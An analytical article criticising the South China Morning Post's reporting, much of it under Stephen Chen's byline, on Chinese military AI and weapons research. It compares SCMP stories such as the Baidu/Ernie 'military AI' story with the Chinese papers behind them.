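# Criticism of Stephen Chen's reporting on Chinese military AI

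## How a Chinese journal paper becomes a news story

Stephen Chen is the science news editor of the South China Morning Post (SCMP), an English-language newspaper in Hong Kong, and has worked there since 2006. He covers Chinese research, much of it military, including missiles, drones, microwave weapons and artificial intelligence (AI). Many SCMP stories on these subjects rest on one article in a Chinese academic journal, with no second source for the main claim. News outlets and policy analysts abroad often repeat these stories. Critics say the SCMP makes proposals, computer simulations and laboratory tests sound like weapons that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, already has.

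In its profile of Chen (2026), the SCMP credits its editor with a large number of exclusive stories, "some highly controversial or shrouded in secrecy". It is unclear from the wording whether the controversy concerns the stories or the research. In November 2025, Chen's byline appeared on eleven stories, one of them shared with two colleagues. Their subjects included a power system for space weapons, a thorium reactor for a cargo ship, a gold deposit in Xinjiang, a simulated attack on the Starlink satellite network and an AI system that helps engineers dig a railway tunnel. Nobody is a specialist in all of these fields, so a reporter who covers them at that pace has to rely on the researchers' own account of their work or find an outside expert who can judge it.

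### The main critic and his charges

The most detailed criticism comes from Zichen Wang, who writes Pekingnology, an English-language newsletter about China. In January 2024 he published *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu*, about a story that linked a PLA laboratory to the Chinese technology company Baidu. A story about an undersea cable cutter prompted a broader critique in March 2025, *Some Troubled Science Reporting at South China Morning Post*, which compares nine SCMP stories from a period of about a year with the Chinese papers behind them. Wang describes himself as "just a guy with a newsletter" and says nobody requested or paid for the review. In 2021, a Pekingnology post led The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal to correct opinion articles.

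Wang accuses the SCMP of:

- presenting early findings, concepts and designs as finished equipment;
- tying research to current conflicts without evidence of a connection;
- crediting "China" or its government with the work of individual researchers;
- taking a single paper at face value, with no comment from outside experts;
- concentrating on research with military uses, in a way that no English-language outlet routinely applies to Western science;
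- leaving out links to the papers.

The charge about outside comment is slightly too broad, because two of the stories Wang quotes record attempts to get a response. The SCMP asked the chip maker Nvidia about Chinese engine research that used one of its products, and it asked the scientists behind an ocean survey about an accident to a US submarine. Both declined to comment. But neither question went to an independent specialist who could have assessed the research.

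Wang also picked the nine stories because he thought they were bad, so they illustrate what can go wrong in this kind of reporting but not how often it does. Only two of the nine are about AI, one involving a water cannon and the other the Nvidia chip. Most of the evidence therefore concerns the SCMP's military science coverage in general.

Wang did not name any reporter in his Pekingnology article and asked readers not to either. He wrote that a "tiny group" of bylines accounted for most of the nine stories, and he blamed "a systemic erosion of editorial standards". His findings are therefore about the newspaper. Several people write about science for the SCMP, and a given criticism applies to Chen only if Chen's byline is on the story. Even then, others may share the responsibility. Several of Wang's complaints are about headlines, and at most newspapers someone other than the reporter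 writes the headline. Readers also can't tell from Chen's title who edited a particular article.

Neither Chen nor the SCMP appears to have replied publicly to the March 2025 review or explained how the science desk chooses and checks papers. The newspaper has corrected individual stories, including the one about Baidu.

### From the journal to the newspaper

Some of the exaggeration in a story about a single paper can come from the researchers, who work at a university, a defence company or a military academy. A reporter can quote them accurately and still pass on an inflated claim. In October 2024 the SCMP reported that a team at Shanghai University had attacked three encryption methods with a quantum computer built by the Canadian company D-Wave. The most alarming words in the story, "real and substantial threat", were the researchers' own.

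Someone then has to find the paper. Wang located the papers behind the nine stories in China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), a database that requires a subscription and Chinese-language searches. The rest of the literature tends to get left out at this point, so readers of the eventual story cannot tell whether other teams have obtained the same result or whether the idea is ten years old. A reporter who picks out the articles with military uses will also give a skewed picture of Chinese research, even if every story is accurate.

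Next the reporter condenses the paper into English for non-specialists. Qualifications and comparisons are the easiest things to cut, but readers often need them to understand a result. The Shanghai team wrote in its abstract that its quantum attacks had matched the performance of traditional mathematical methods. According to Pekingnology, the SCMP left that out, along with the team's remark that it had validated its approach "conceptually". The SCMP did report that the method could not yet recover the actual passcode, but only in the seventh paragraph. Wang rated this one of the milder cases.

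Most of the papers Wang collected have an official English title and abstract, so an editor who reads no Chinese could compare a draft story with the authors' own summary. But authors may describe their test conditions and remaining work only in the Chinese body of the paper.

The news story adds a headline and geopolitical context to the summary, and these can change what the story is about. In August 2024 the SCMP ran a story under a headline that began "Huawei's polar code beats Nato protocol". A polar code is a way of encoding data so that a receiver can correct errors in transmission. The paper was about underwater communication, and its connection with Huawei was slight. Five pages in, it mentioned that one component of its method came from a paper that Huawei researchers had presented at a conference in 2017. The SCMP later removed Huawei from the headline and opening paragraph, and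 added a note that polar codes are widely used and do not belong to Huawei alone.

Headlines on some of Chen's stories also go further than the tests they describe. In December 2025 Chen reported that Northwestern Polytechnical University had flown what could be China's first openly reported test of autonomous refuelling in the air, with one unmanned aircraft as the tanker and another as the receiver. According to the headline, the test "extends China's drone swarm delivery range to US homeland". A month earlier, a story about a trial of a robotic vehicle for mining cobalt on the seabed ran under a headline about China crossing the "US second island chain", a string of American military bases in the Pacific. Both headlines may be geographically accurate, but a refuelling test between two aircraft doesn't show that a swarm can cross an ocean, and the mining trial had no stated military purpose.

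Finally, the SCMP publishes the story without a link to the paper, which Wang regards as a policy of keeping readers on the newspaper's own pages. The stories usually name the journal and the lead researcher, and often the date of publication, which is how Wang could trace the papers. Those details are of little use to readers who don't know Chinese or don't subscribe to CNKI, and a link alone would not give non-subscribers access. Wang uploaded the papers himself to solve this problem, and a newspaper could provide much of the same benefit by printing the paper's English abstract under the story.

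A public talk can become a news story in the same way. *Is China Really Arming Tiangong?*, an article on the website China in Space, traces an SCMP story about plans to arm the Tiangong space station with "self-defence bots" to a 90-minute popular science lecture by a researcher at the National Space Science Center. The researcher only briefly mentioned small robots that might push away an intruding spacecraft, and described no actual plan for the station. A recording was freely available on the Chinese social network Weibo, so a link would have let readers who understand Chinese check the context.

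### How much weight a paper can bear

SCMP stories often describe their source as "peer-reviewed". Peer review means other researchers read a manuscript before publication and advise the editor on whether the methods and reasoning are sound. Reviewers do not normally repeat the experiment. They do not certify that a device will work outside the test conditions, and it is not their job to predict whether an army will buy it. Even a rigorous review is therefore not evidence of fielded capability, meaning equipment that military units have received and can use in operations.

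Some journals may not review papers rigorously. Wang gives detailed evidence about only one, Mechanical Engineer, which published the cable-cutter paper. The journal promised on its website to decide on every submission within five working days, and it charged authors for publication. One author wrote on an anonymous review site that the journal had accepted their submission the next day without requesting substantive changes. The same person wrote that it had lost its place among China's "core journals", a list of titles that Chinese academics consider better than the rest.

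The five-day promise is the strongest evidence here, because outside reviewers rarely work so fast. The fee is weaker evidence, since respected open-access journals in other countries also charge authors. The comment about next-day acceptance is anonymous and dates from 2015. Wang's nine stories drew on a wide range of publications, and he raised no such doubts about some of them, including the earth science journal Scientia Sinica Terrae and the journal of Beihang University, a leading aerospace university in Beijing. A reporter therefore has to check each journal rather than rely on the label "peer-reviewed".

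Weak papers can also appear in good journals and come from important institutions. The paper behind the Baidu story appeared in a journal belonging to a research institute of China's state shipbuilding group, and its authors worked at a PLA university. But Wang's colleague Yuxuan Jia argued in Pekingnology that the paper fell short of basic academic standards. The authors' employer is a reason to take an interest in their subject, but it does not make their proposal PLA policy.

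To show how rarely Chinese research reaches practical use, Wang cites a government figure that 3.9% of universities' invention patents were in industrial use in 2022. The figure comes from the China National Intellectual Property Administration's annual survey, *2022年中国专利调查报告* (2022), which measured the share of valid patents that someone had used to make a product and bring it to market. For companies' invention patents, the share was 48.1%. The university share had risen to 10.1% by the end of 2025, when the share for research institutes was 17.2%, according to *三年八万件高校和科研机构发明专利落地产业化*, Guo's report on a government press conference in March 2026.

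None of these figures measures what happens to military papers. Papers might be put to use less often than patents, because a patent covers an invention someone thought worth protecting, while a paper may contain only a theory or a simulation. Defence research might be put to use more often than university research in general, because the eventual customer may have ordered the work. CNIPA's test, whether a product is on the market, also fits weapons poorly. The survey is a fair reason to doubt that a university result will soon be in use, but it can't be used to estimate the odds for a particular weapon.

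### The case for the reporting

Wang himself offers much of the defence, calling the SCMP "the most essential global source for news on China today" in Pekingnology. He writes that mainland China has no strong English-language news service of its own, and that visa restrictions have kept out many foreign journalists since the US and Chinese governments' dispute over the expulsion of reporters during Donald Trump's first term. Very few people outside China would search a Chinese database for articles on radar or command systems. The SCMP finds some of these articles and makes English readers aware of them.

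Specialists use the same kind of source. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argue that high-level strategic plans are a poor guide to how China develops AI in practice, and that it helps to read what officers and engineers write. They studied 58 journal articles from 2016 to 2020. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* draws on another 59, from 2020 to 2022, in which Chinese defence experts discuss the obstacles their country faces. Reuters, too, drew on more than 80 papers and patents when it reported in August 2026 that Chinese military researchers had used the output of American AI models to train their own systems (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026).

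The difference is in the number of papers and the kind of claim. Someone who reads 59 articles can identify worries that Chinese experts share, and one careless article will hardly affect the result. If a news story relies on a single paper and that paper is careless, all of the story's evidence is unreliable. Such stories can still have value if they tell readers what the researchers actually did and how little else supports the claim.

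These stories can also give specialists something to work on. In January 2025 the SCMP reported on a Chinese simulation in which American missiles sank a Chinese destroyer. An analyst writing for the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London, began *The Humble Brag* with that story. The analyst found it unremarkable that anti-ship missiles sank a ship in a simulation, and more surprising that Chinese researchers had published the result. Both this story and one Chen wrote in April 2026 count against the view that the newspaper only inflates Chinese power. The later story reported a lead scientist's denial that China's largest underwater drones are meant to target the US West Coast.

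## The Baidu story: a proposal reported as an existing military AI

On Friday 12 January 2024, the South China Morning Post (SCMP) reported in *China’s military lab AI connects to commercial large language models* that a PLA laboratory had an experimental "military AI" and was teaching it about human enemies with the help of two commercial large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that answer written prompts. The two models were Ernie, from Baidu, and Spark, from the Chinese AI company iFlyTek. Baidu's shares fell 11.5% in Hong Kong on the next trading day, and the newspaper then corrected part of the story.

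Wang's critique and Baidu's statements name the SCMP but no reporter. Chen's authorship is unconfirmed, so the story is evidence about the newspaper, not about Chen.

### What the researchers proposed

The story rests on one paper by four researchers at the Information Engineering University of the PLA's Strategic Support Force, then the branch for space, cyber and electronic warfare. *Research on situation awareness agent based on large models* (Sun, Liao et al., 2024) addresses the difficulty commanders have in seeing where events are heading from the large amount of information a battlefield produces. It proposes a "situation awareness agent", a program that would predict how a battle might develop from its current state. The SCMP and Wang date the paper to December 2023, while a library catalogue gives 1 April 2024, probably because the journal put it online before the formal issue.

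The design has components for memory, planning, execution and evaluation. An LLM would serve as the agent's long-term memory, because it holds general knowledge that a suitable prompt can bring out. The planning component would turn incoming information into prompts, and the LLM's answers would become a plan. Before any fighting, the evaluation component could test plans in a virtual environment. After the battle, the agent would use data from it to correct its stored knowledge. The agent would present several ways events could unfold, and people would make the final decision.

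The authors had not built this agent. In their conclusion, which Pekingnology prints in Chinese with an English translation, they describe the work as "a preliminary idea and attempt". They still had to work out how to quickly produce training data for the memory component.

The SCMP described the agent in the present tense, writing that the military AI "can convert vast amounts of sensor data" into words or images, pass them to the commercial models and then generate further prompts automatically. Wang correctly objects that no such data or system existed. But the passage comes close to what the planning component was meant to do, so the reporter probably mistook a description of the design for a description of an existing system.

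### Two prompts about Libya and one about the Gulf War

The researchers left most of the design out of their trials. They used a general-purpose LLM in place of the agent's memory and, instead of building a planning component, treated the LLM's answer as the opponent's next move. They report three prompts, which Pekingnology reproduces with the answers.

The first prompt went to Ernie and concerned an American attack on Libya. It listed the forces on both sides, including Libyan missile brigades east and west of Tripoli and 24 American F-111F bombers, and named Muammar Gaddafi's headquarters as a target. The authors asked for a plan of attack and the route of the reconnaissance flights, and told Ernie to assume that the Americans would destroy the air defences before striking the main targets. Ernie's answer divided the aircraft among tasks and assigned half the F-111Fs to reconnaissance.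 The published part of the answer doesn't include a route.

In the second prompt they asked Ernie how Libya should respond if it learnt of the plan. The answer was to concentrate air defences around places such as Tripoli and Benghazi, fire anti-ship missiles at the American carriers, jam American aircraft, resist any landing and cooperate with countries such as Russia.

Sun and colleagues found that Ernie could allocate tasks to types of aircraft, but only in general terms. After the second prompt, they concluded that LLMs had some ability to predict, but that the predictions were not good enough for situation awareness. They called the countermeasures "still too general" to help a commander think through the different ways a battle might go.

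They then gave Spark a map from the Gulf War of 1991 and asked for the next moves of six American and Arab formations. Spark predicted that two would advance towards Basra in Iraq and four towards Hafar al-Batin. The authors welcomed this answer as more specific. But Hafar al-Batin is in Saudi Arabia, where the American-led coalition had assembled its troops before attacking north into Iraq and Kuwait, so Spark appears to have predicted that most of the formations would move backwards.

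The SCMP wrote that the models "successfully predicted the next move of the US military" in Libya. The evidence for this is very weak. The authors had told Ernie in the prompt that the attack would come in two phases. Wang's colleague Jia adds that the attack was well documented, so Ernie may have learnt about it in training. She also points out that the authors gave no criteria for judging an answer and did not publish the prompts in full.

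The table sets the story's main claims against the paper, as Pekingnology quotes it.

| The SCMP's claim | What the researchers wrote | Where the discrepancy came from |
|---|---|---|
| A PLA laboratory has an experimental military AI | They proposed a design for one | The reporter's inference |
| The laboratory "forged a physical link" between its AI and the two LLMs | Wang found no link of any kind in the paper | The reporter's inference, later withdrawn |
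| The military AI gave Ernie the details of both armies | An "agent" describes the battlefield in one passage, but the next has no stated subject | Unclear writing in the paper |
| The process is "completely free of human involvement" | A machine would predict the outcome "fully automatically" | A definition read as a test result |
| The models predicted the American move after several rounds of dialogue | Ernie's answers to two prompts were too general | The reporter's overstatement |
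| The military AI created a detailed map for Spark | The authors turned a map of a well-known battle into an image | The reporter's inference |
| With the map, predictions "met practical application requirements" | The predictions became more specific | The reporter's overstatement |
| The scenario was a US invasion of Libya in 2011 | The forces listed fit 1986 | An apparent error of fact |
| Sun called the published work "the tip of the iceberg" | Wang could not find the expression in the paper | Unknown |

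The equipment listed in Ernie's answer shows that the 2011 date is wrong. The US Air Force retired the F-111F in the 1990s, and the two aircraft carriers, the America and the Coral Sea, had also left service long before 2011. The list fits April 1986, when American aircraft bombed Tripoli and Benghazi and hit Gaddafi's compound. Jia gives the right year but names Operation Prairie Fire, a naval operation from the month before. The year makes little difference for judging Ernie, since both dates are well before its training. But anyone with a basic knowledge of American military aircraft would have noticed the mistake, which suggests that nobody with that knowledge checked the story.

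### The dispute over "fully automatic"

Sun and colleagues wrote that a machine would work out the results of combat 全自动 (*quan zidong*), literally "fully automatic". The SCMP translated this as "completely free of human involvement", which Wang calls "the key mistranslation". Wang prefers "of its own volition" and argues from the context that the phrase refers to a chatbot producing an answer by itself and that answer becoming the next prompt. A person would still have to write the first prompt and, with Ernie, enter each later one, because Ernie does not prompt itself.

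On the phrase alone, the SCMP has the better case. A fully automatic process runs without people, and nothing in the Chinese corresponds to "volition". Jia's translation of the same passage, further down in Pekingnology, uses "This automated process", which is also closer to the SCMP's version than to Wang's.

Wang is nevertheless right that the SCMP's sentence was false. Sun and colleagues used the phrase to define "intelligent situational deduction" as having a machine predict the outcome of a battle in this way. The SCMP applied it to a process supposedly already running between a military AI and two commercial models. An accurate translation of 全自动 would not by itself have prevented this mistake.

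The paper's wording made other mistakes easy. It labelled the Libya exercise an agent's "prediction experiment" and said that "an agent" described the battlefield in natural language. A reader who took that literally would conclude that an agent existed and had supplied Ernie with information. The next paragraph, on how the prompt came about, has no grammatical subject in Chinese (Wang inserts "[we]" in his translation), so the grammar doesn't settle who wrote the prompts. Stronger evidence that an agent didn't write them is that the planning component, which would have written prompts, had been left out, and that the paper called the whole agent a preliminary idea.

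The word "experiment" also overstates what took place. The authors used 试验 (*shìyàn*), which can mean just a trial or test, in that section's heading, but they called the Libya exercise a 实验 (*shíyàn*), the usual word for a scientific experiment. The SCMP repeated their description without telling readers that the exercise consisted of asking a chatbot a few questions.

Jia's translation in Pekingnology also contains a technical mistake, rendering "LLM" in the Chinese text as "Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM)", an older type of neural network. The mistake does not affect her argument, but it shows how easy the paper is to mistranslate, even for someone trying to correct another person's errors.

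### The share price and the correction

In the first version of its article, the SCMP attributed the "physical link" to "scientists involved in the project" and said further down that Sun's team had given no details of it. Wang takes this as a sign that the reporter had looked for a link in the paper and not found one, which seems the most likely explanation.

Baidu responded on Saturday 13 January, telling the SCMP that it had no partnership with the university and no knowledge of the project, and that if the researchers had used its model, they would have used the public version. Baidu's shares still fell 11.5% on Monday 15 January, closing at HK$100.50, while Hong Kong's main share index ended the day flat, according to the Investing.com report *Baidu sinks 11.5%, refutes report linking Ernie AI to Chinese military* (2024). Wang puts the loss in market value at HK$36 billion.

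Investors feared that the US government might impose sanctions on Chinese companies to stop them working with the PLA, according to OODA Loop's *Baidu sinks most since 2022 despite denying links to PLA AI*. They also had trouble checking the claim, because an online link to the paper led to an error message for users in Hong Kong and Taiwan.

Monday's figure may overstate the story's effect, however. Baidu's New York shares had already fallen 7% on the Friday, to US$109.11, according to Yicai Global's *Baidu’s ChatGPT-Like Ernie Bot Is Not Linked to Chinese Army*. Each represents eight Hong Kong shares, so that price was equivalent to about HK$106 per Hong Kong share, below the previous Hong Kong close of about HK$113.50. Roughly half of Monday's fall therefore brought the Hong Kong price into line with New York. The SCMP story came out on the Friday and may have caused that day's fall too,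 but other news could have contributed.

Wang gives two dates for the correction. In January 2024 he wrote that the SCMP had marked the change on its page at 6:04 pm on Monday. In his March 2025 Pekingnology review, he wrote that the correction appeared on Tuesday afternoon, after the market closed. The Monday date is right. Baidu noted in *Response to Media Reports* (2024), its announcement to the Hong Kong stock exchange dated Monday 15 January, that the SCMP had already "clarified and corrected" its story. Goldstein (2024) described the new wording in *Baidu denies Chinese military link after report sent stock tumbling* at 7:32 that morning in New York, or 8:32 pm in Hong Kong.

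The SCMP's correction and Baidu's announcement both came out on Monday evening, so Wang's critique, which he said he published in the early hours of Tuesday, cannot have prompted the correction. In 2025 he said the critique came before the correction and called it "the only publicly available rebuttal at the time". The critique was at most one of several reasons Baidu's shares partly recovered on Tuesday morning.

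In its correction, the SCMP replaced the claim that the laboratory had "forged a physical link" with the statement that it had "tested its AI system on" Ernie and Spark, and added a note that there was "no dedicated line between the two". The new statement was also wrong, because the laboratory had no such system to test. The amended article still includes the claims of an existing military AI, no human involvement and a successful prediction, as well as the year 2011. Its headline still describes the military AI as connecting to commercial models, directly above a line reporting Baidu's denial of a direct link.

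These remaining claims continued to circulate. The Israeli website iHLS repeated in *China’s New AI Model Predicts Movements on the Battlefield* that the process needed no human involvement, citing another website's retelling of the SCMP story. In July 2024, Caballero and Jenkins, who both work at the US Air Force's graduate school, wrote in *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications* that China "employs" Ernie to predict human behaviour on the battlefield. Whatever their immediate source was, nothing in the SCMP's correction contradicted that claim.

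### The story that remained

Wang summed up his critique in a subtitle saying that there was no military AI and no experiment on Ernie or Spark, "and thus no link with PLA". The last claim goes too far if it denies more than a link between the companies and the PLA. The authors worked for a PLA university and asked a commercial Chinese chatbot about an American attack, aiming to build a tool for commanders.

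Jia also lists three other papers by members of the team, on programs that play wargames and on generating tactics for land combat. Their titles suggest that the team may have had some military AI, though they don't prove that the university had working software. It is safer to conclude only that the paper behind the SCMP story does not describe a military AI and that the SCMP offered no other evidence of one.

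The SCMP could have accurately reported that PLA researchers had tried out Baidu's public chatbot as a possible part of a future battlefield adviser and found its answers too vague. That would have been a small but legitimate story in January 2024. The newspaper did describe the work as preliminary and mention that Ernie's forecasts were sometimes vague. But it also presented the paper as the first time the Chinese military had "publicly confirmed" using commercial LLMs, although four academics publishing in a journal do not speak for the military. Other sources have since provided better support for the general concern, including *Artificial Eyes*, a June 2025 analysis in which Recorded Future judged it very likely that the PLA had adapted Chinese and foreign LLMs for intelligence work.

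Some of the other replies to the story were also misleading. Baidu's announcement listed Ernie with several GPT models that the paper had "mentioned". The GPT models probably came from the paper's table of existing agents, whereas Ernie answered two of the researchers' three prompts. *Baidu strongly denies rumor of link between its AI tool and China’s* (2024), in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, then reported that the researchers had received responses from all of these models. It also quoted an analyst who believed the SCMP had relied on a "cooperation document" involving Baidu, but the source was a journal paper and no such document appears in it. The Global Times was more accurate than the SCMP in reporting that the researchers themselves had entered the details of the forces.

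### The correction about Huawei

The SCMP also removed Huawei from its August 2024 story on underwater communication. The new headline was "China sets a new record in South China Sea submarine communication test".

The original claim had a small factual basis. A polar code converts a noisy channel into a set of virtual channels, some much more reliable than others, so the sender has to rank them and send the data through the best ones. According to the passage that Pekingnology quotes, the researchers took their ranking method from the Huawei conference paper because it works without information about the current state of the channel. Using a published technique is normal in research and did not make their system a Huawei product.

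The correction note is still misleading because "not only owned by Huawei" implies that Huawei is one of the code's owners. The Turkish engineer Erdal Arıkan invented polar codes, and Huawei later developed techniques for using them. The newspaper did not tell readers how slight the company's connection with the research was, or why it had also removed the comparison with Nato from the headline.

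## Simulations and laboratory tests reported as working weapons

The researchers in the Baidu story had only designed their battlefield agent. In most of the other disputed stories, researchers had run a simulation or tested a device, and the SCMP made the work sound further along than it was. Military technology typically goes through five stages:

- an idea, such as a design on paper;
- a simulation, which is a test on a computer model and depends on the assumptions put into it;
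- a laboratory test of a real device or program under controlled conditions;
- a field trial in conditions close to those of the intended use;
- fielded capability.

The table covers nine SCMP stories and compares the stage the research had reached with the stage a reader would infer from the headline and opening. Wang criticised the first four stories in Pekingnology. For the other five, the third column is based on the story's own account of the work.

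| Story | Byline | Stage of the research | Stage suggested by the headline and opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypersonic chip, April 2024 | Chen | Laboratory test of an engine controller | Field trial in an aircraft |
| Water cannon, April 2024 | Probably Chen | Test on land | Field trial in rough conditions |
| F-22 radar, April 2024 | Unconfirmed | Simulation | Fielded capability |
| Stealth fabric, March 2025 | Unconfirmed | Laboratory test | Fielded capability |
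| AI commander, June 2024 | Chen | Simulation | Simulation |
| Aerial refuelling, December 2025 | Chen | Field trial | Fielded capability in the headline, field trial in the opening |
| Rifle drone, January 2026 | Chen | Field trial at short range | Field trial at short range |
| Microwave device, February 2026 | Chen | Working component | Weapon in the headline, component in the opening |
| Battlefield AI, April 2026 | Chao Kong | Use in a simulated landing | Fielded capability |

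### The chip in a hypersonic aircraft

In April 2024, Chen's *Tech war* reported that Chinese researchers had "installed" a Jetson TX2i, a small Nvidia computer module, in an aircraft that could fly at more than seven times the speed of sound (Mach 7). In *One-dimensional modeling of scramjet based on GPU parallel acceleration*, Wen, Su and colleagues (2024) used the module in an electronic controller to calculate a mathematical model of a scramjet, an engine that burns fuel in air flowing through it faster than sound. They had no aircraft, and Mach 4, 5, 6 and 7 were settings in the model.

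A controller that could run such a model during flight could use it to adjust the fuel supply or detect faults, but detailed three-dimensional models are far too slow to run in flight. Wen and colleagues represented the engine as a line of up to 500 points and calculated average conditions, such as pressure and temperature, at each one. Calculating each point normally requires the result from the point before it, so the program has to work through them in order. The researchers instead used the neighbouring point's result from the previous round of calculation, so the module could work on all the points at once. This made almost no difference to the results, and the largest error in pressure was about 6 parts in 100,000.

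With 500 points at Mach 7, the original program took 1,414 milliseconds on the module's main processor. Ordinary improvements to the code and settings cut that to 162 milliseconds, and calculating the points in parallel cut it to 24, just under the target of 25. The "6.7 times" in the abstract is only the speedup from the last step. The total speedup was about 59 times, but much of that came from fixing slow code.

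Several of Chen's other claims also differ from the paper:

- Chen cited the team as saying that the module was ideal for adjusting the fuel supply during flight and for finding and handling faults. In the printed paper, that list describes what engineers commonly use engine models for, whatever chip they run on.
- According to the story, the module increased the range and stability of hypersonic vehicles and reduced development costs. Wen and colleagues measured calculation times and numerical errors, and reported no such gains.
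- Chen called the paper a "step-by-step guide" that would let anyone with a cheap AI chip improve a hypersonic weapon. The researchers referred readers to other publications for many of the formulas, and a user would also need a scramjet.

The printed version came out six months after Chen's story, so the online version he used may have had slightly different wording. But it is unlikely that the online version mentioned an aircraft and the printed version did not.

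The story also has little to do with AI. Engineers often use the TX2i to run AI programs, but here it solved equations for the flow of air and fuel, without any machine learning.

Chen did include the main limitation. In the 17th paragraph, by Wang's count, the team says that applying "[the AI chip]" to hypersonic vehicles would require more work on the air inlet, shock waves and data. This contradicts the second paragraph, in which the chip is already in an aircraft. Chen added the words in square brackets, and the quotation in the South China Morning Post's *Tech war* leaves out the first half of the original sentence, in which the researchers say they modelled only the combustion chamber. Shephard Media, a defence trade publisher, picked up the stronger claim in *China turns to US-made AI chips to boost hypersonic weapon performance*, reporting that researchers had used the chip to improve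 the engine "on a hypersonic weapon".

Wang, by contrast, understates the research when he calls it "basically, some mathematical optimizations". The Beijing Power Machinery Institute, which employs two of the authors, had built the controller specifically to run engine models on board. Chen could have written an accurate and still newsworthy story that Chinese engineers were testing an American module, free of US export controls, for a future scramjet controller.

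### The water cannon and the meaning of "AI"

Three days earlier, the SCMP had reported that an "AI-controlled" water cannon would "change the game in South China Sea", where Chinese coastguard ships have used water cannons against Philippine vessels. The Italian news site Blitz Quotidiano credits the story to Chen, so he probably wrote it.

A water cannon on a rolling ship is hard to aim. According to the abstract that Wang reproduces, the researchers used motion sensors to measure how the ship was moving and a statistical model to compensate. A camera also recorded where the water landed, and the program adjusted its model of the jet to bring the water closer to the target. Together these corrections reduced the error by more than 33%.

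The SCMP reported in *Subdue the enemy without fighting* that the cannon had an error of only two metres in four-metre waves and high winds. Wang concluded from the paper's pictures that the cannon stood on the ground beside a small river. If Wang is right, the researchers must have simulated the waves, either by moving the cannon's mount or in software, which is a reasonable way to test an aiming system but is not a trial at sea.

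The improvement is also smaller than the headline suggests. The SCMP put it at 33 to 54%, so a conventional automatic cannon would have missed by roughly three to four metres instead of two. That difference might matter to a crew aiming at a windscreen, but much less to one just trying to hit a ship.

Wang also doubts that a camera and an algorithm amount to AI. The SCMP has a reasonable defence here, because according to the abstract, the system uses backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks. However, the abstract doesn't specify whether the jet model is a neural network, and the statistical model for the ship's motion is a much older kind of technique. "AI-assisted aiming" would be fair on this evidence, but "AI-controlled" suggests that the software decides what to attack. The SCMP wrote that the cannon could identify targets automatically, but the only use of the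 camera mentioned in the abstract is to see where the water falls.

Wang also objects, less convincingly, that the phrase "subdue the enemy without fighting" came from an "entirely unrelated" paper. The text of the SCMP article attributed it to researchers at a Chinese coastguard academy, who had written about non-lethal weapons on ships, including water cannons. The headline merges the two papers, but their subjects are closely related.

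### How the F-22 became 60,000 times more visible

Radar cross-section measures, as an area, how strongly an object shows up on radar. In *Chinese scientists increase F-22 fighter jet’s radar signature 60,000 times* (April 2024), the South China Morning Post put the cross-section of the F-22, an American stealth fighter, at 1 square centimetre. It claimed that a new Chinese method could make a fighter of the same configuration appear as large on radar as an ordinary fighter with a cross-section of over 6 square metres.

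Wang searched the Chinese paper for the figure of 60,000 and could not find it. It follows from the two numbers in the story:

6 m² ÷ 0.0001 m² = 60,000

The result depends on the value for the F-22, which is secret. Wang found the same estimate in a 2005 magazine article, which gave the F-22's cross-section from the front as −40 on a logarithmic scale. On this scale, 0 is one square metre and each step of 10 is a factor of ten, so −40 is one square centimetre. But the centre of a diagram in the Chinese paper, which Wang thinks the SCMP took to represent an F-22, is at about −30. Using that value, which is ten times as large, would reduce the increase from 60,000 to 6,000.

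A radar's detection range grows with the fourth root of the aircraft's radar cross-section, other things being equal. If real, a 60,000-fold increase in cross-section would let the radar detect the aircraft from about 16 times as far away, and a 6,000-fold increase from about 9 times as far.

But the method doesn't increase the cross-section. An aircraft's cross-section depends on its shape and materials, the radar's wavelength and the viewing angle. Stealth aircraft are hardest to detect from the front and can be much easier to detect from other angles. In *A resource optimization allocation algorithm for radar networked system*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose predicting the aircraft's cross-section from each radar's position and dividing the network's beams and power accordingly. The 6 square metres may be the cross-section from a favourable angle. Further down, the SCMP correctly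 explains that the network concentrates on the aircraft's "most exposed azimuth", or direction, which is quite different from the claim in the headline.

Huang and colleagues tested the algorithm in a simulation, where it tracked stealth aircraft more accurately than a method that describes the radar cross-section only statistically. Wang's extracts from the paper show that the researchers ran the simulation 100 times for 240 seconds each and timed the algorithm on a single computer. They also assumed that the radar network already knew the target's cross-section from every relevant angle. Nobody outside the American programme is likely to have data that complete for the F-22.

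The SCMP mentioned that an enemy aircraft's signature might differ from earlier intelligence, but presented this as a problem the team had solved. It did not tell readers that the results came from a simulation. According to the subheading, the innovation "enables China's radar system to pinpoint F-22 real-time position". Wang counted 21 mentions of the F-22 in the story and none in the paper.

In September 2024 the SCMP connected another radar paper with the F-22. This time the researchers had done an outdoor experiment, detecting a small commercial drone by how it disturbed signals from a Starlink satellite. They had to steer the drone repeatedly across the line between the satellite and the receiver. In their simulation, a drone at a height of 100 metres was detectable only within a horizontal distance of about 77 metres from that line. Wang says the research was about something "completely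 different" from stealth aircraft. That is not quite right, because the abstract lists "anti-stealth" among the advantages of this type of radar. But finding a fighter whose position is unknown is much harder than detecting one small drone on a known path.

### Two accurate headlines

Chen's *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander in a PLA laboratory* is much more careful about the stage of the research. The headline mentions the laboratory, and in the second sentence Chen writes that the program is "strictly confined" to a laboratory at the National Defence University's Joint Operations College in Shijiazhuang. The program commands all branches of the PLA, but only in computer war games. Chen also explains that the Communist Party reserves command of the real armed forces for its Central Military Commission.

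The story's weakness is Chen's claim that the program "mirrors the human commander in all ways", including experience, thought patterns and personality. To support this, the researchers would have to show that the program makes the same decisions as a particular officer across many different situations, and the story's opening gives no such evidence. The word "cage" also implies that war-game software might escape.

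The headline about the rifle drone is accurate too. In January 2026 Chen reported that a drone carrying a standard assault rifle had fired 20 single shots at a target 100 metres away and hit it every time. The headline gives the 100% hit rate and the distance, and calls the event a test. Chen says in the story that the drone was hovering 10 metres up and that the target was a board 50 centimetres square.

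Twenty shots are too few to show that the drone would always hit, even under the same conditions. If its true hit rate were 86%, it would still have about a 5% chance of hitting 20 times out of 20:

0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05

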